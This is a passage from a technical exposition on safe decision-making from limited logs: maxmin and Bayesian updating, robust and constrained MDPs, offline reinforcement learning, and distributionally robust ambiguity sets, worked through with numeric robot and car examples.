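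With 20 clean records, the second rule makes the judgment too optimistic again. A failure rate of p gives those records a probability of (1 − p)^20, which is highest at p = 0. If the set initially contains every fixed rate from 0% to 100%, the rule keeps only zero, as it would after a single clean record, and "worst-case" reasoning over the remaining set gives the plug-in estimate.

Full Bayesian updating has the opposite problem with this set. Bayes' rule shifts probability among the failure rates a prior allows, so it can't change a prior that puts all its probability on one rate. Even a million clean records would leave every rate below 100% in the set. If each prior instead spreads its probability over many rates, clean records do lower its average failure rate. For example, a pessimistic prior with density 3p² over the failure rate p has an average of 75%, which falls to 12.5% after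 20 clean records.

*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) gives axioms for updating every prior. Pires accepts that keeping a prior that gave the observed events a tiny probability may seem extreme, but she argues that someone cautious enough to use maxmin would not reject a prior without being sure it was wrong.

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, instead keep each theory whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the best theory's. After 20 clean records the best likelihood is 1, so they would keep a theory if (1 − p)^20 is at least that fraction.

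| Fraction of the best likelihood required | Highest failure rate kept | Worst-case value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best fit only) | 0% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 6.3 |
| 0.149 | 9.1% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 13.9% | −5.3 |
| 0.01 | 20.6% | −12.6 |

A threshold of 0.05 gives the same range as the 95% upper bound, because both keep every p for which (1 − p)^20 is at least 0.05. The ranges match exactly only when there are no recorded failures.

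Other proposals also lie between the two extremes. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, lets the threshold depend on what happened. Cheng instead moves every prior part of the way towards the best-fitting ones before applying Bayes' rule. In this example, that means mixing each prior with one that gives the action no chance of failing. If the set contains every possible prior over failure rates and each moves only a tenth of the way, then after 20 clean records the highest failure chance in the set is 5.2%, and continuing has a worst-case value of 4.2. A clean log shifts weight towards the "never fails" part of each mixture, so a small step has a large effect.

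Selecting models by fit can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the decision. In the corridor, suppose going back works on the ice in one model but not in another. The log contains no such attempt, so this difference cannot affect how well they fit. But if the optimistic model gives a probability of 51% to one recorded sensor reading and the other gives it 49%, keeping only the best fit eliminates the pessimistic model. A threshold of 0.05 would keep it after one such reading but eliminate it after 75 independent readings with the same small difference. The remaining model would then imply that the robot can escape from the ice, even though it was selected only on evidence about a sensor.

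One way to avoid this is to judge the models' fit separately from their assumptions about untried actions. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) gives a related maxim, that one should keep the conditional beliefs in which one has more confidence and give up only those in which one has less. An engineer who is confident that wheels slip on ice would not give up that belief because a model that denies it fits slightly better in other conditions.

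Epstein and Schneider repeat their test as new data arrive, so a theory that fails it can later return to the set. With a fixed log, no later data can restore a theory that was wrongly eliminated.

Their work also shows why more records may not remove ambiguity. In one example, each draw comes from a new urn with five balls. One ball has the same colour in every urn, but a different administrator chooses the other four each time, with at least one of each colour. After enough draws, an observer can learn the colour of the fixed ball but still doesn't know which colours the next administrator will choose. Driving records can have the same structure. If the car's brakes stay the same from day to day but road conditions change in ways that nobody understands well, a long clean record gives no firm bound on tomorrow's risk.

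### Objections to planning for the worst

As critics complain, maxmin can lead to paralysis when data are missing. With no records, the failure rate could be as high as 100%, so continuing has a worst-case value of −100 and maxmin always requires stopping. If the log is fixed and a new action needs 32 clean records before anyone may take it, some useful actions will never qualify. A Bayesian with a uniform prior and no records would also stop, because an average failure rate of 50% gives continuing an expected value of −45. A Bayesian with an optimistic enough prior would continue, but without any evidence. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, report an argument by Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler that the Bayesian approach is limited because it doesn't allow the answer "I don't know".

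Another complaint is that the answer depends on the choice of set. In the example, a 95% confidence level leads to stopping and an 80% level to continuing, with the same log and payoffs. No decision rule can remove this dependence, but an analyst can report the level at which the choice changes, here about 85%. If a small change in the confidence level reverses the decision, the log provides little support for either choice. A confidence level also covers only sampling error, so someone has to decide separately which models of unrecorded conditions, such as wet days, belong in the set.

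Bayesians have a more fundamental objection. Ellsberg has an exasperated defender of Savage ask, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" A good probability estimate already gives them appropriate weight. If the average failure rate over many such decisions really is 4.5%, always stopping gives up 5 points each time. Ellsberg's imagined decision maker replies that he knows his best estimate is based on little information. He would rely on it when betting pennies, but for large stakes he also wants to know how much he could reasonably expect to lose.

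Gilboa and Marinacci add that Savage's axioms may give someone a reason to adopt a probability but not a way to choose which one. They entered the same 70-year-old man's details into five online heart-disease calculators and got ten-year risks between 25% and 53%. Averaging the five would give a single number, but choosing the weights would be as arbitrary as choosing a set. The case for averaging is much stronger when there is evidence for the weights, such as known failure rates from many similar machines. There may be no such evidence for an action that nobody has tried on ice.

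### A fallback needs evidence too

The example so far has assumed that stopping always has a value of 0. On a motorway, stopping can cause a crash. Suppose stopping has a value of 0 if it goes well and −100 if it doesn't, and the log has 30 clean records of it. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5%, so its worst-case value is −9.5. Continuing has only 20 clean records and a higher upper bound, but its worst-case value is −5.3 because success has a value of 10. Continuing is now the maxmin choice.

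The evidence about continuing has not changed, and continuing could still fail 13.9% of the time. Maxmin selects the option with the least bad worst case even when every option is dangerous, so its recommendation is not evidence that an action is safe.

The same problem affects safety filters, which check each proposed action and substitute a fallback if the check fails. MoViL is such a filter, and it does not check its fallback. A filter can guarantee safety only if its fallback is safe from the state where it is used. Braking may be a reliable fallback 50 metres from the wall but not at 30, so the filter has to intervene while braking still works.

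People often treat their current behaviour as the safe default. Ellsberg noted that people who are averse to ambiguity favour familiar strategies because the risks seem well known, but he warned that this confidence "may be self-deceptive, based on ignoring some treacherous possibilities". A long log without failures makes this mistake easy to make about a behaviour policy, particularly if someone stopped the runs just before they would have failed.

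### "Cannot tell" as a verdict

Choosing an action is a different task from judging whether a state is feasible. A decision rule must always produce a choice, since even doing nothing is a choice, but a judgment about feasibility can remain open. In the original example, maxmin selects continuing after 32 clean records, even though the failure rate could still be as high as 8.9%. The payoffs justify taking that risk, but this falls far short of showing that the action never fails.

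A set of models supports more than two verdicts:

| What the models in the set imply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One policy is safe in every model | Safe, if the system follows that policy |
| Every model has a safe policy, but no policy is safe in all of them | A safe way exists, but cannot tell which |
| Some models have a safe policy and others have none | Cannot tell |
| No model has a safe policy | Doomed |

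The second row describes the robot that has to turn left or right. If either of the two models is true, the robot's state is feasible by the definition in the first section, because some policy would avoid failure forever. But the robot can't use this fact, because nobody can identify that policy from the log. A system that treats the state as safe to enter will crash if it then guesses wrong. For deciding what to do, the second row therefore belongs with "cannot tell".

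When outcomes are random, the verdict also needs a tolerance, because a finite log cannot show that a failure rate is exactly zero. If the tolerance is 1%, a range of 0% to 13.9% includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates, so the verdict is "cannot tell". It becomes "safe" only when the upper bound falls below 1%, which takes 299 records if none contains a failure. It becomes "unsafe" only when the lower bound rises above 1%, which requires recorded failures.

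Gilboa and Marinacci describe a rule by the economist Truman Bewley that also leaves some comparisons open. It ranks one option above another only if that option has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. In the original example, continuing is better by 10 if the failure rate is zero and worse by 5.3 if it is 13.9%, so Bewley's rule gives no ranking. A system can still reach a decision by keeping the status quo until some alternative is better under every probability, or by applying maxmin to the same set. Gilboa and Marinacci report axioms under which one set of probabilities produces both the incomplete ranking and the maxmin choice. A system could therefore record "cannot tell" as its judgment and still stop the car.

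Separating "cannot tell" from "unsafe" would also make some false unsafe verdicts more informative. When a method that uses only logged actions rejects cell 3 of the corridor because no operator went back from there, it gives the same output as for a cell where every action has failed. With a "cannot tell" verdict, engineers would know that they need a record of going back, although they would have to collect it outside the fixed log. A method that always answers "cannot tell" is useless even though it never makes a false judgment, so a fair test has to count how often a method gives that answer and measure what happens when the system then uses its fallback.

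## How is the worst case carried through many steps?

A car that continues after 20 clean records soon faces another decision, in a new state with few records of its own. A worst-case rule must therefore combine the uncertainty at each step with the uncertainty at all later steps. Robust Markov decision processes do this by replacing the single probability distribution over next states with a set of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set. A policy's value is its result under the least favourable distribution in that set.

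Researchers developed robust MDPs because the best solution may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often can't estimate accurately, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) presents the problem as a game in which a planner chooses a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the probabilities that hurt it most. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use past observations to build a region that contains the unknown probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

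### The robust feasibility update

Let N(s,a) contain every next state that at least one model in the ambiguity set allows after action a in state s. The robust form of the feasibility equation is

V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of max over s' in N(s,a) of V(s')}.

The system picks the best action, and the calculation then assumes the worst next state. Because the action is chosen first, the same action has to work in every model. The robot that must turn left or right without knowing which way is safe therefore gets a positive value.

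In the corridor with the icy slope, the log contains no attempt to go back from cell 4 or cell 5. Suppose the ambiguity set holds two models, one in which going back works on the ice and one in which the robot slides towards the pit. Going back from cell 5 could then lead to cell 4 or to the pit, so cell 5 gets the pit's value of +1. Going back from cell 4 could lead to cell 3 or cell 5, so cell 4 gets cell 5's value, which is also +1. The estimated safe set is cells 1 to 3, which is correct. If the slope had no ice, rejecting cells 4 and 5 would be a false unsafe verdict.

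The estimated safe set lies inside the safe set of every model in the ambiguity set. To prove this for a finite number of actions, let K be the set of states with V at or below zero.

1. V is never below h, so no state in K has failed.
2. Each state in K has an action after which every possible next state also has a value at or below zero. Whichever model is true, that action keeps the system in K.
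3. A policy that always takes such an action stays in K for ever, so every state in K is feasible in every model.

The argument doesn't apply to a discounted update, because discounting can give a state a negative value even when all its actions lead to states with positive values. It also doesn't cover models outside the ambiguity set. If going back works on the ice in both models, N(4, back) contains only cell 3. Cell 4 then gets a value of −1, and the robot drives onto the ice. PROCO's theorem also required the predictions to include the true next state.

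Random outcomes cause a different problem. Since no finite log can rule out failure completely, failure is always among the possible outcomes. The equation then rejects every state, unless someone knows from another source which outcomes are impossible. A more useful calculation bounds the probability of surviving k more steps:

W_k(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of the sum over s' of p(s') × W_{k−1}(s').

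Here P(s,a) is the ambiguity set for one state and action. W is always 0 in a failed state, and W_0 is 1 in every other state. At each step the calculation uses the worst probabilities in the set, so the resulting policy survives with probability at least W in every model the sets allow.

### What rectangularity allows

This calculation finds the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. Rectangularity is the assumption that the adversary's choice for one state and action never limits its other choices. Iyengar proves that, under this assumption, a step-by-step calculation gives the exact worst-case value of the best policy. The planner also needs no memory or randomness, since a fixed action for each state and time step is enough.

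If 1,000 state-action pairs each have two candidate distributions, there are 2^1000 combinations, but a rectangular calculation needs only 2,000 evaluations per round. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui found that a certain type of set added practically no computation. For general sets, Wiesemann and colleagues showed that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The best policy may also need randomness and a memory of the past.

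However, with rectangularity, the robust update can reject a state that is safe in every model. Suppose a car has two independent brakes, A and B, and engineers know that exactly one is faulty but not which. The car has enough room to try A and switch to B if it doesn't slow down. This policy is safe in both models. But a rectangular adversary can make A fail on the first step and B on the second, so the robust update rejects the state even though no model in the original set has two faulty brakes.

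Iyengar cautions that such an adversary is not always appropriate, particularly over an infinite horizon, though he says its effects are not serious if the planner considers only stationary policies, which always do the same thing in the same state. But a stationary policy cannot depend on whether brake A has just failed unless the state includes that fact.

### Plans that survive new information

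In decision theory, rectangularity is the condition under which someone will stick to a plan. Preferences are dynamically consistent if a plan that looks best now still looks best when it is time to carry it out. Maxmin preferences can violate this, as Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones shows.

A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mixture, while the probability for "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. Maxmin therefore selects "black or yellow". Suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. Updating every possible mixture by Bayes' rule gives red a chance between 1/3 and 1, and black a chance between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the person wants to switch to red. But someone who plans to switch whenever the ball isn't yellow has in effect chosen "red or yellow", the bet they first rejected.

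Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set of probabilities is rectangular and the person updates each member by Bayes' rule. Making the urn's set rectangular requires combining every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the non-yellow balls. The resulting set includes an urn with only red balls, which contradicts the known count of 30. With this larger set, "black or yellow" has a worst case of zero, so the person prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never switches, but this consistency comes from ignoring the known number of red balls.

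A rectangular set loses information about the car with two brakes in the same way. It cannot represent the fact that exactly one brake is faulty, because that fact links two steps.

### Ten states with 20 clean records each

The cost grows with the length of the path. Suppose a path crosses ten states, and the log contains 20 independent records of the required action in each, none with a failure. The 95% upper bound on each failure rate is 13.9%. If all ten rates take their worst value at once, the probability of surviving the path is

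(1 − 0.139)^10 = 22%.

If all ten states instead share one failure rate, all 200 records can be used to estimate it. The upper bound falls to 1.5%, and the survival probability is at least 0.985^10, or about 86%. If each state has a separate worst case, guaranteeing 86% would take 200 clean records per state, ten times as many in total. On a path of 100 states with 20 records each, the separate bounds would guarantee a survival probability of only about 3 in ten million.

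Neither 22% nor 86% is corrected for multiple comparisons. The 22% relies on ten independent 95% bounds, and the chance that all of them hold may be as low as 60%. A standard correction uses 99.5% bounds instead, which lowers the 22% to 7%. The 86% relies on only one bound, on the shared rate, so it needs no correction for this path. But if a method searched 100 separately logged paths for one with a clean record, each path would need a stricter bound, and the guarantee would fall from 86% to 68%.

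The 86% figure can also be derived without assuming that the ten states share one rate. Joining one record from each state makes a run of ten steps, and the log yields 20 such runs without using any record twice. All 20 succeed. If the true probability of surviving a run were below 86%, the chance of 20 successes would be below 5%.

| Treatment of the ten states | Guaranteed survival |
|---|---|
| Separate worst cases, 95% bound for each | 22% |
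| Separate worst cases, 99.5% bound for each | 7% |
| One shared failure rate | 86% |
| Rates may differ, one test of the whole path | 86% |

The 22% figure is low because it is calculated with a failure rate of 13.9% in every state. At those rates, the chance of 200 clean records would be about one in ten trillion. The log practically rules out this combination, but a rectangular set includes it because it limits each rate separately. A set based on the whole-path test would exclude it, but that set isn't rectangular, so the step-by-step calculation can't use it to search for the best policy.

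The whole-path test and the shared rate give the same answer here only because every state has the same number of records. Suppose nine states have 22 records each and the tenth has two. The log still contains 200 clean records, so a method that assumes a shared rate still gives 86%. The whole-path test can assemble only two complete runs, so it guarantees 22%. If the tenth state has no records, the whole-path test guarantees nothing. The shared-rate method still gives 86% from the other 198 records, but its only basis for including the tenth state is the assumption that all states share one rate.

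In *IID*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) distinguish identical experiments from those that are only indistinguishable. Ten stretches of road are identical if they all have the same surface. If the engineers just know equally little about each stretch, the ten are indistinguishable, but one of them may be icy.

### Sharing evidence between states

Sometimes engineers know how the uncertain probabilities are related. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the rover's position, while the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

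Their method pools the records of transitions that have the same formula and computes a confidence interval for each formula. Each interval limits the possible values of θ₁ and θ₂, and the method keeps only the values that satisfy every limit. Records from one position can therefore narrow the range at another, even one with no records in the log. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the resulting worst-case value is a valid lower bound on a policy's true value at the chosen confidence level, provided the formulas are correct.

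They compared the methods on 100,000 simulated runs per task at 99.9% confidence. In the smallest rover task, pooling identical formulas alone put the best policy's chance of success between 0% and 79.7%. Combining all the limits narrowed this range to 48.8–51.5% and raised computing time from 92 to 115 seconds. In the smallest of three aircraft tasks, the range narrowed from 67.0–81.4% to 71.9–76.7%.

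The full set of possible models in this method is not rectangular, so finding the best policy for it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge it into a rectangular set, which keeps the guarantee but restores some of the adversary's freedom. Suppose a drone clears one gap with probability θ and the next with probability 1 − θ, where θ depends on the wind and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If θ is the same at both gaps, the drone clears both at least 16% of the time, but an adversary that can choose θ separately at each gap can reduce this to 4%. Keeping more of the link between steps restricts the adversary more but takes more computing time. Their tightest version exceeded its two-hour limit on all three rover tasks.

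The data can also contradict the assumed formulas. If no values of θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy all the limits, the method returns an empty set. At 99.9% confidence, correct formulas would produce this result at most once in 1,000 logs, so an empty set is strong evidence that a formula is wrong. The method can then fall back on the separate intervals. But if a formula is wrong only on ice and the log has no records from ice, this check can miss the error.

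For robots with continuous states, researchers often use an ensemble of learned models instead of an explicit set. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, warn that rectangular sets can be too conservative in many state dimensions. At each step, their method uses whichever model in the ensemble gives the lowest value. This makes it more cautious where the models disagree, which tends to happen where data are scarce. But the worst model can still change from one step to the next, as in a rectangular set. They measured reward in their tests but did not measure constraint violations.

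Another approach takes less computation because it adds the worst case only when the robot acts. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) take an already trained robot, simulate its possible actions, and shift each predicted state slightly towards one with a lower learned value. For a single step, this matches the robust calculation. Over several steps it doesn't, because the learned value doesn't account for later disturbances. Suppose one possible next state has a high learned value, but one more disturbance there would cause a crash, while another has a middling value but is safe under any disturbance. The method would treat the second state as the worst case and miss the crash. Longer simulations did make a hopping robot more robust to changes in its weight, but Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee.

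### Pursuing reward under a worst-case constraint

A robot has to do its job as well as stay safe. The goal in a robust constrained MDP is therefore to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that satisfy a constraint in the worst case. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) requires the expected total of a second quantity, called utility, to reach a threshold under every model in the set. If each safe step earns a utility of 1 and the threshold equals the number of steps, a policy satisfies the constraint only if every step is safe.

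The worst model for reward need not be the worst for utility, so memory is useful even with a rectangular set. In one of their examples, chance gives the system either one unit of reward or one unit of utility, each with a probability of about 50%. The system then chooses which to collect next, and it needs one unit of utility in total. With memory, it collects whichever it is missing and always ends with one of each. Without memory, it has to choose utility often enough to meet the constraint even when chance mostly gives reward. If the probabilities can shift by ten percentage points either way, it has to choose utility 60% of the time, and its guaranteed reward falls from 1 to 0.8. Ganguly and Ghosh solve this by including in the state how much utility is still needed.

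They prove that their algorithm comes within ε of the best worst-case reward and violates the constraint by at most ε, with high probability. For two common types of ambiguity set, the number of samples grows as

|S| × |A| × H⁵ / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps. For 100 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this is four billion before constants. The samples have to come from a simulator that can start from any state and action. A fixed log cannot provide that, so the result does not cover learning from a log with gaps.

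The allowed violation comes from a slack term. At step h, the algorithm requires the estimated worst-case utility, measured relative to what the system still needs, to be at least −(H − h + 1)ε rather than zero. Without this slack, estimation errors could make the algorithm reject the best policy for appearing to violate the constraint, and Ganguly and Ghosh could no longer guarantee a reward close to the best.

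This is reasonable for a budget but not for a hard constraint. With one unit of utility per safe step, a violation of 0.1 could mean one unsafe step in every ten runs. To protect against false safe verdicts, the margin would have to be reversed, so that the algorithm accepts a policy only if its estimate exceeds zero by more than the possible error. The algorithm would then reject some good policies, and with little data it might reject them all.

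In a state where no action meets even the relaxed constraint, Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm maximises reward and ignores the constraint. They argue that their policy has a negligible chance of reaching such states, but that argument doesn't apply when a system's log has so little data that its starting state already fails the test. FISOR's rule of limiting violations in such states would be a better default. The system should also report that it found no policy with a guarantee.

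### Logged actions as a robust MDP

Restricting a method to logged actions can look like an alternative to worst-case planning. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, which first appeared in December 2025, prove that it is a particular robust MDP. They consider reward learners that take the maximum only over actions recorded in the next state. The matching ambiguity set has two parts:

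- For a logged state and action, it contains only the observed frequencies of rewards and next states.
- For an unlogged state and action, the system moves to an artificial state that it can never leave, and the reward may have any distribution between −r_max and r_max.

In the worst case, the learner receives a reward of −r_max at every step after taking an unlogged action. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives the action a value of −100, the lowest possible, so the learner never ranks it above a logged action.

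This is why the restriction does not correct optimism about lucky records. It applies maximum pessimism to an action with no records, but none once the action has a single record. In the feasibility setting, the containment proof would therefore apply only if the log showed every possible outcome of every logged action.

### Averaging over models instead

Ni and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative, which maximises average reward over the models that fit the log. They illustrate it with a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. In the log, one machine pays out half the time and the other is never played. A sufficiently cautious learner always uses the first machine, whereas a Bayesian learner tries the second for a while and stays with it if it pays better. If it pays worse, the learner returns to the first, having lost only a few plays.

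For robots, the NEUBAY algorithm trains 100 networks to predict what follows each action. It picks one network for each simulated run and keeps it until the run ends, so the rules of the simulated world stay the same throughout. The policy has a memory of earlier steps and can adapt to the world it seems to be in. The car with two brakes could learn in this way that A is faulty and switch to B, but it survives only because it has room for a second attempt. If trying an unlogged action once could cause a crash, the policy may not get a chance to use what it learns from the result.

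NEUBAY does not penalise unlogged actions, so it limits overestimated values by simulating long runs, often of 64 to 512 steps. The value estimate at the end of a run of H steps is multiplied by γ^H, which for γ = 0.99 is 90% after ten steps but 0.6% after 512. A run stops early if the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement limit so that 10% of the logged steps exceeded it, the average score on 12 simulated movement tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

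The table compares NEUBAY with the best competing method on each group of tasks. For the last two groups, the comparison includes only methods that also learn a model of the environment.

| Tasks | Number of logs | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL movement | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

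NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven of the 33 logs, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on five of the seven logs with moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 medium-quality logs with narrow coverage. Careful operators tend to produce narrow logs. On one narrow log, from a hopping robot, adding a penalty for uncertainty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, although penalties made the maze results worse.

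Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each log by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice in the field but impossible when only the log is available. They suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

### What reward scores reveal about safety

Reward benchmarks can show how much a method's caution reduces its performance, and whether its model is accurate enough to control a robot at all. They also give some information about safety. In the hopping task, for example, a fall ends the run and so reduces the reward.

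But average reward can hide rare failures, just as average cost can. A policy that scores 100 in 95% of runs and crashes and scores zero in the rest would rank above one that scores 90 every time and never crashes.

Ni and colleagues also tested each trained policy on the D4RL movement tasks in only 20 runs. Even if a policy never fell in those runs, its failure rate could be as high as 13.9%. Reward scores also don't show whether a method judged a state correctly, since a robot can earn a high score because it never enters the states that its method wrongly considers safe. Testing those judgments requires starting the robot in such states, or comparing the estimated safe set with a known one, as Wang and Zhang did for the Dubins car.

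## Which models belong in the set when some outcomes were never seen?

A worst-case rule protects only against the models in its ambiguity set. If a log contains no failures, some widely used sets contain no model in which failure can happen, so their worst case is as optimistic as the plug-in estimate. Other sets include models in which failure is possible, so their worst case is more cautious. For the action with 20 clean records, the highest failure probability in the set can range from 0% to about 30%, depending on how one measures closeness to the log.

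### Optimizing against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a set:

min over decisions x of max over P in the set of E_P[loss(x, Z)],

where Z is the uncertain outcome. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as a blend of two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes that the distribution is known, while robust optimization ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome. DRO has the same form as maxmin expected utility, and a robust MDP applies it at every step.

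The first such sets, from 1958, contained every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so these sets include many implausible distributions. Newer sets contain every distribution within a chosen radius of a reference distribution, usually the frequencies in the log.

For safety, the loss is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, so the worst-case expected loss is the highest failure probability in the set. P̂ denotes the logged frequencies, and p is the failure probability under another distribution P. After 20 records without a failure, P̂ gives the safe outcome 100% and failure 0%.

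### Sets that only reweight recorded outcomes

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P̂), is the sum over outcomes of P × ln(P/P̂). For the clean log it is

p ln(p/0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/1).

If p is above zero, the first term is infinite, so no finite radius is large enough to include P. The set therefore contains only the distribution with p = 0, so the worst-case failure probability is 0% for any finite radius and any number of clean records, even one.

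The Pearson chi-square set fails for the same reason. Its distance is the sum of (P − P̂)²/P̂, so a model that gives an unseen outcome probability p > 0 adds the term p²/0, which is infinite. Both sets include models that shift probability between logged outcomes, but none that give probability to an unseen one. If the log had contained one failure in 20, both sets could have included models with a failure probability well above 5%.

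Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, classify distance measures by whether they can "pop" an outcome, meaning give it a positive probability when its logged frequency is zero. They tested one that can, the reversed divergence KL(P̂‖P), on a power-station planning problem with six scenarios. When five scenarios had been observed once each and the sixth, the most expensive, had never been observed, the sixth scenario's worst-case probability was 63%, whereas under KL(P‖P̂) it would have been zero.

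According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, KL is the most common divergence in both that field and DRO. Papers don't all use the name for the same set, though. Love and Bayraksan list three that call the reversed version "Kullback-Leibler". Total variation, described below, is also ambiguous. It can allow unseen outcomes, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version that can't.

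Love and Bayraksan recommend measures that cannot "pop" scenarios, meaning they keep unobserved scenarios at zero probability, when the scenarios come only from observation and there is little theory about the problem. This may be reasonable for planning costs, where nobody can list the missing scenarios. But it is bad advice for judging safety, because the missing scenario that matters is failure, which everyone knows should be on the list.

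The problem also arises when the reference is a learned model's prediction. Suppose a network predicts with probability 1 that going back works on the icy part of the corridor. Any KL(P‖P̂) set around that prediction contains nothing else, so the robot drives onto the ice however large the radius is.

### Sets that leave room for a first failure

Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the answer. For the clean log, KL(P̂‖P) is 1 × ln(1/(1 − p)), and the failure term drops out because its logged frequency is zero. A radius ρ therefore allows

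−ln(1 − p) ≤ ρ, so p ≤ 1 − e^(−ρ).

With ρ = ln(20)/20 = 0.15, the worst case is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%, which is the exact bound from the first section. The two match because the set contains every distribution that gives the observed data at least a chosen likelihood, here 5% of the highest possible. Kuhn and colleagues call this a likelihood set. The extra caution takes little computing time. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) solves a core step of the robust calculation for these sets in time that grows almost in proportion to the number of next states.

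Reversing the chi-square distance gives the Neyman version, which equals p²/(1 − p) + p²/p = p/(1 − p) for a clean log. A radius of r then allows failure probabilities up to r/(1 + r).

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Here it is (p + p)/2 = p, so the worst-case failure probability is simply the radius. To choose the radius, one can use the Weissman inequality, a standard limit on how far logged frequencies stray from the true ones. With two outcomes, the sum of the absolute errors exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Setting this to 5% and substituting ε = 2p gives

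p = √(ln 40 / 2n),

which is 30.4% for n = 20. This is more than twice the exact bound because the inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where logged frequencies fluctuate most.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If every recorded outcome is a distance d from failure, moving a share p of the probability to failure takes p × d of work. A set of radius r around the recorded distribution therefore includes models that give failure a probability as high as r/d, capped at 100%.

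Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses a set of priors instead of a distance. Each prior counts as s imaginary records, and the set contains every way of dividing them between failure and safety. If a share t of them are failures, the estimated failure probability after n clean records is st/(n + s). With s = 2 and 20 clean records, the estimate is highest when both imaginary records are failures, at 2/22 = 9.1%.

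The table gives the worst-case failure probability in each set. The chi-square radius follows a standard formula explained later in this section. The Wasserstein row is for a car that always stopped five metres from a wall, and it uses an illustrative radius of 0.5 metres that shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

| Set | Radius or setting | 0 records | 20 clean | 200 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
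| KL(P‖P̂), Pearson chi-square | any | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model | s = 2 | 100% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Wasserstein | r/d, with d = 5 m | 100% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Likelihood set, KL(P̂‖P) | ln(20)/n | 100% | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Neyman chi-square | 3.84/n | 100% | 16.1% | 1.9% |
| Total variation | Weissman, 95% | 100% | 30.4% | 9.6% |

These differences can change the decision. In the earlier example, continuing was worth 10 if safe and −100 if it failed. With the same log and payoffs, the worst-case value of continuing is 10 under the KL set, exactly 0 under Walley's model, −5.3 under the likelihood set and −23.4 under total variation.

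Walley's figure is lower than the exact bound because it is the highest average failure rate under any prior in the set, and the true rate can exceed that average. An action that fails 9.1% of the time would still produce 20 clean records 15% of the time.

### What the Wasserstein answer assumes about distance

A Wasserstein set takes into account how close each run came to a crash, whereas the other sets treat a car that stopped five metres from the wall and one that stopped ten centimetres from it as the same safe outcome. Suppose 19 of the 20 runs ended five metres from the wall and one ended half a metre from it. In the worst case, the near miss's 5% probability is moved to the wall first, which uses 0.025 of the 0.5-metre budget. The rest is enough to move another 9.5% from five metres away. The worst-case crash probability is therefore 14.5%, compared with 10% if all the runs had ended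 at five metres.

This is useful if outcomes become less likely the further they are from the recorded ones, but that may not hold on ice. A car that stops five metres short of a wall on every dry day might slide into it on the first icy one, with no near misses in between. Measuring distance in metres makes this crash look unlikely, even though it takes only a change in the weather.

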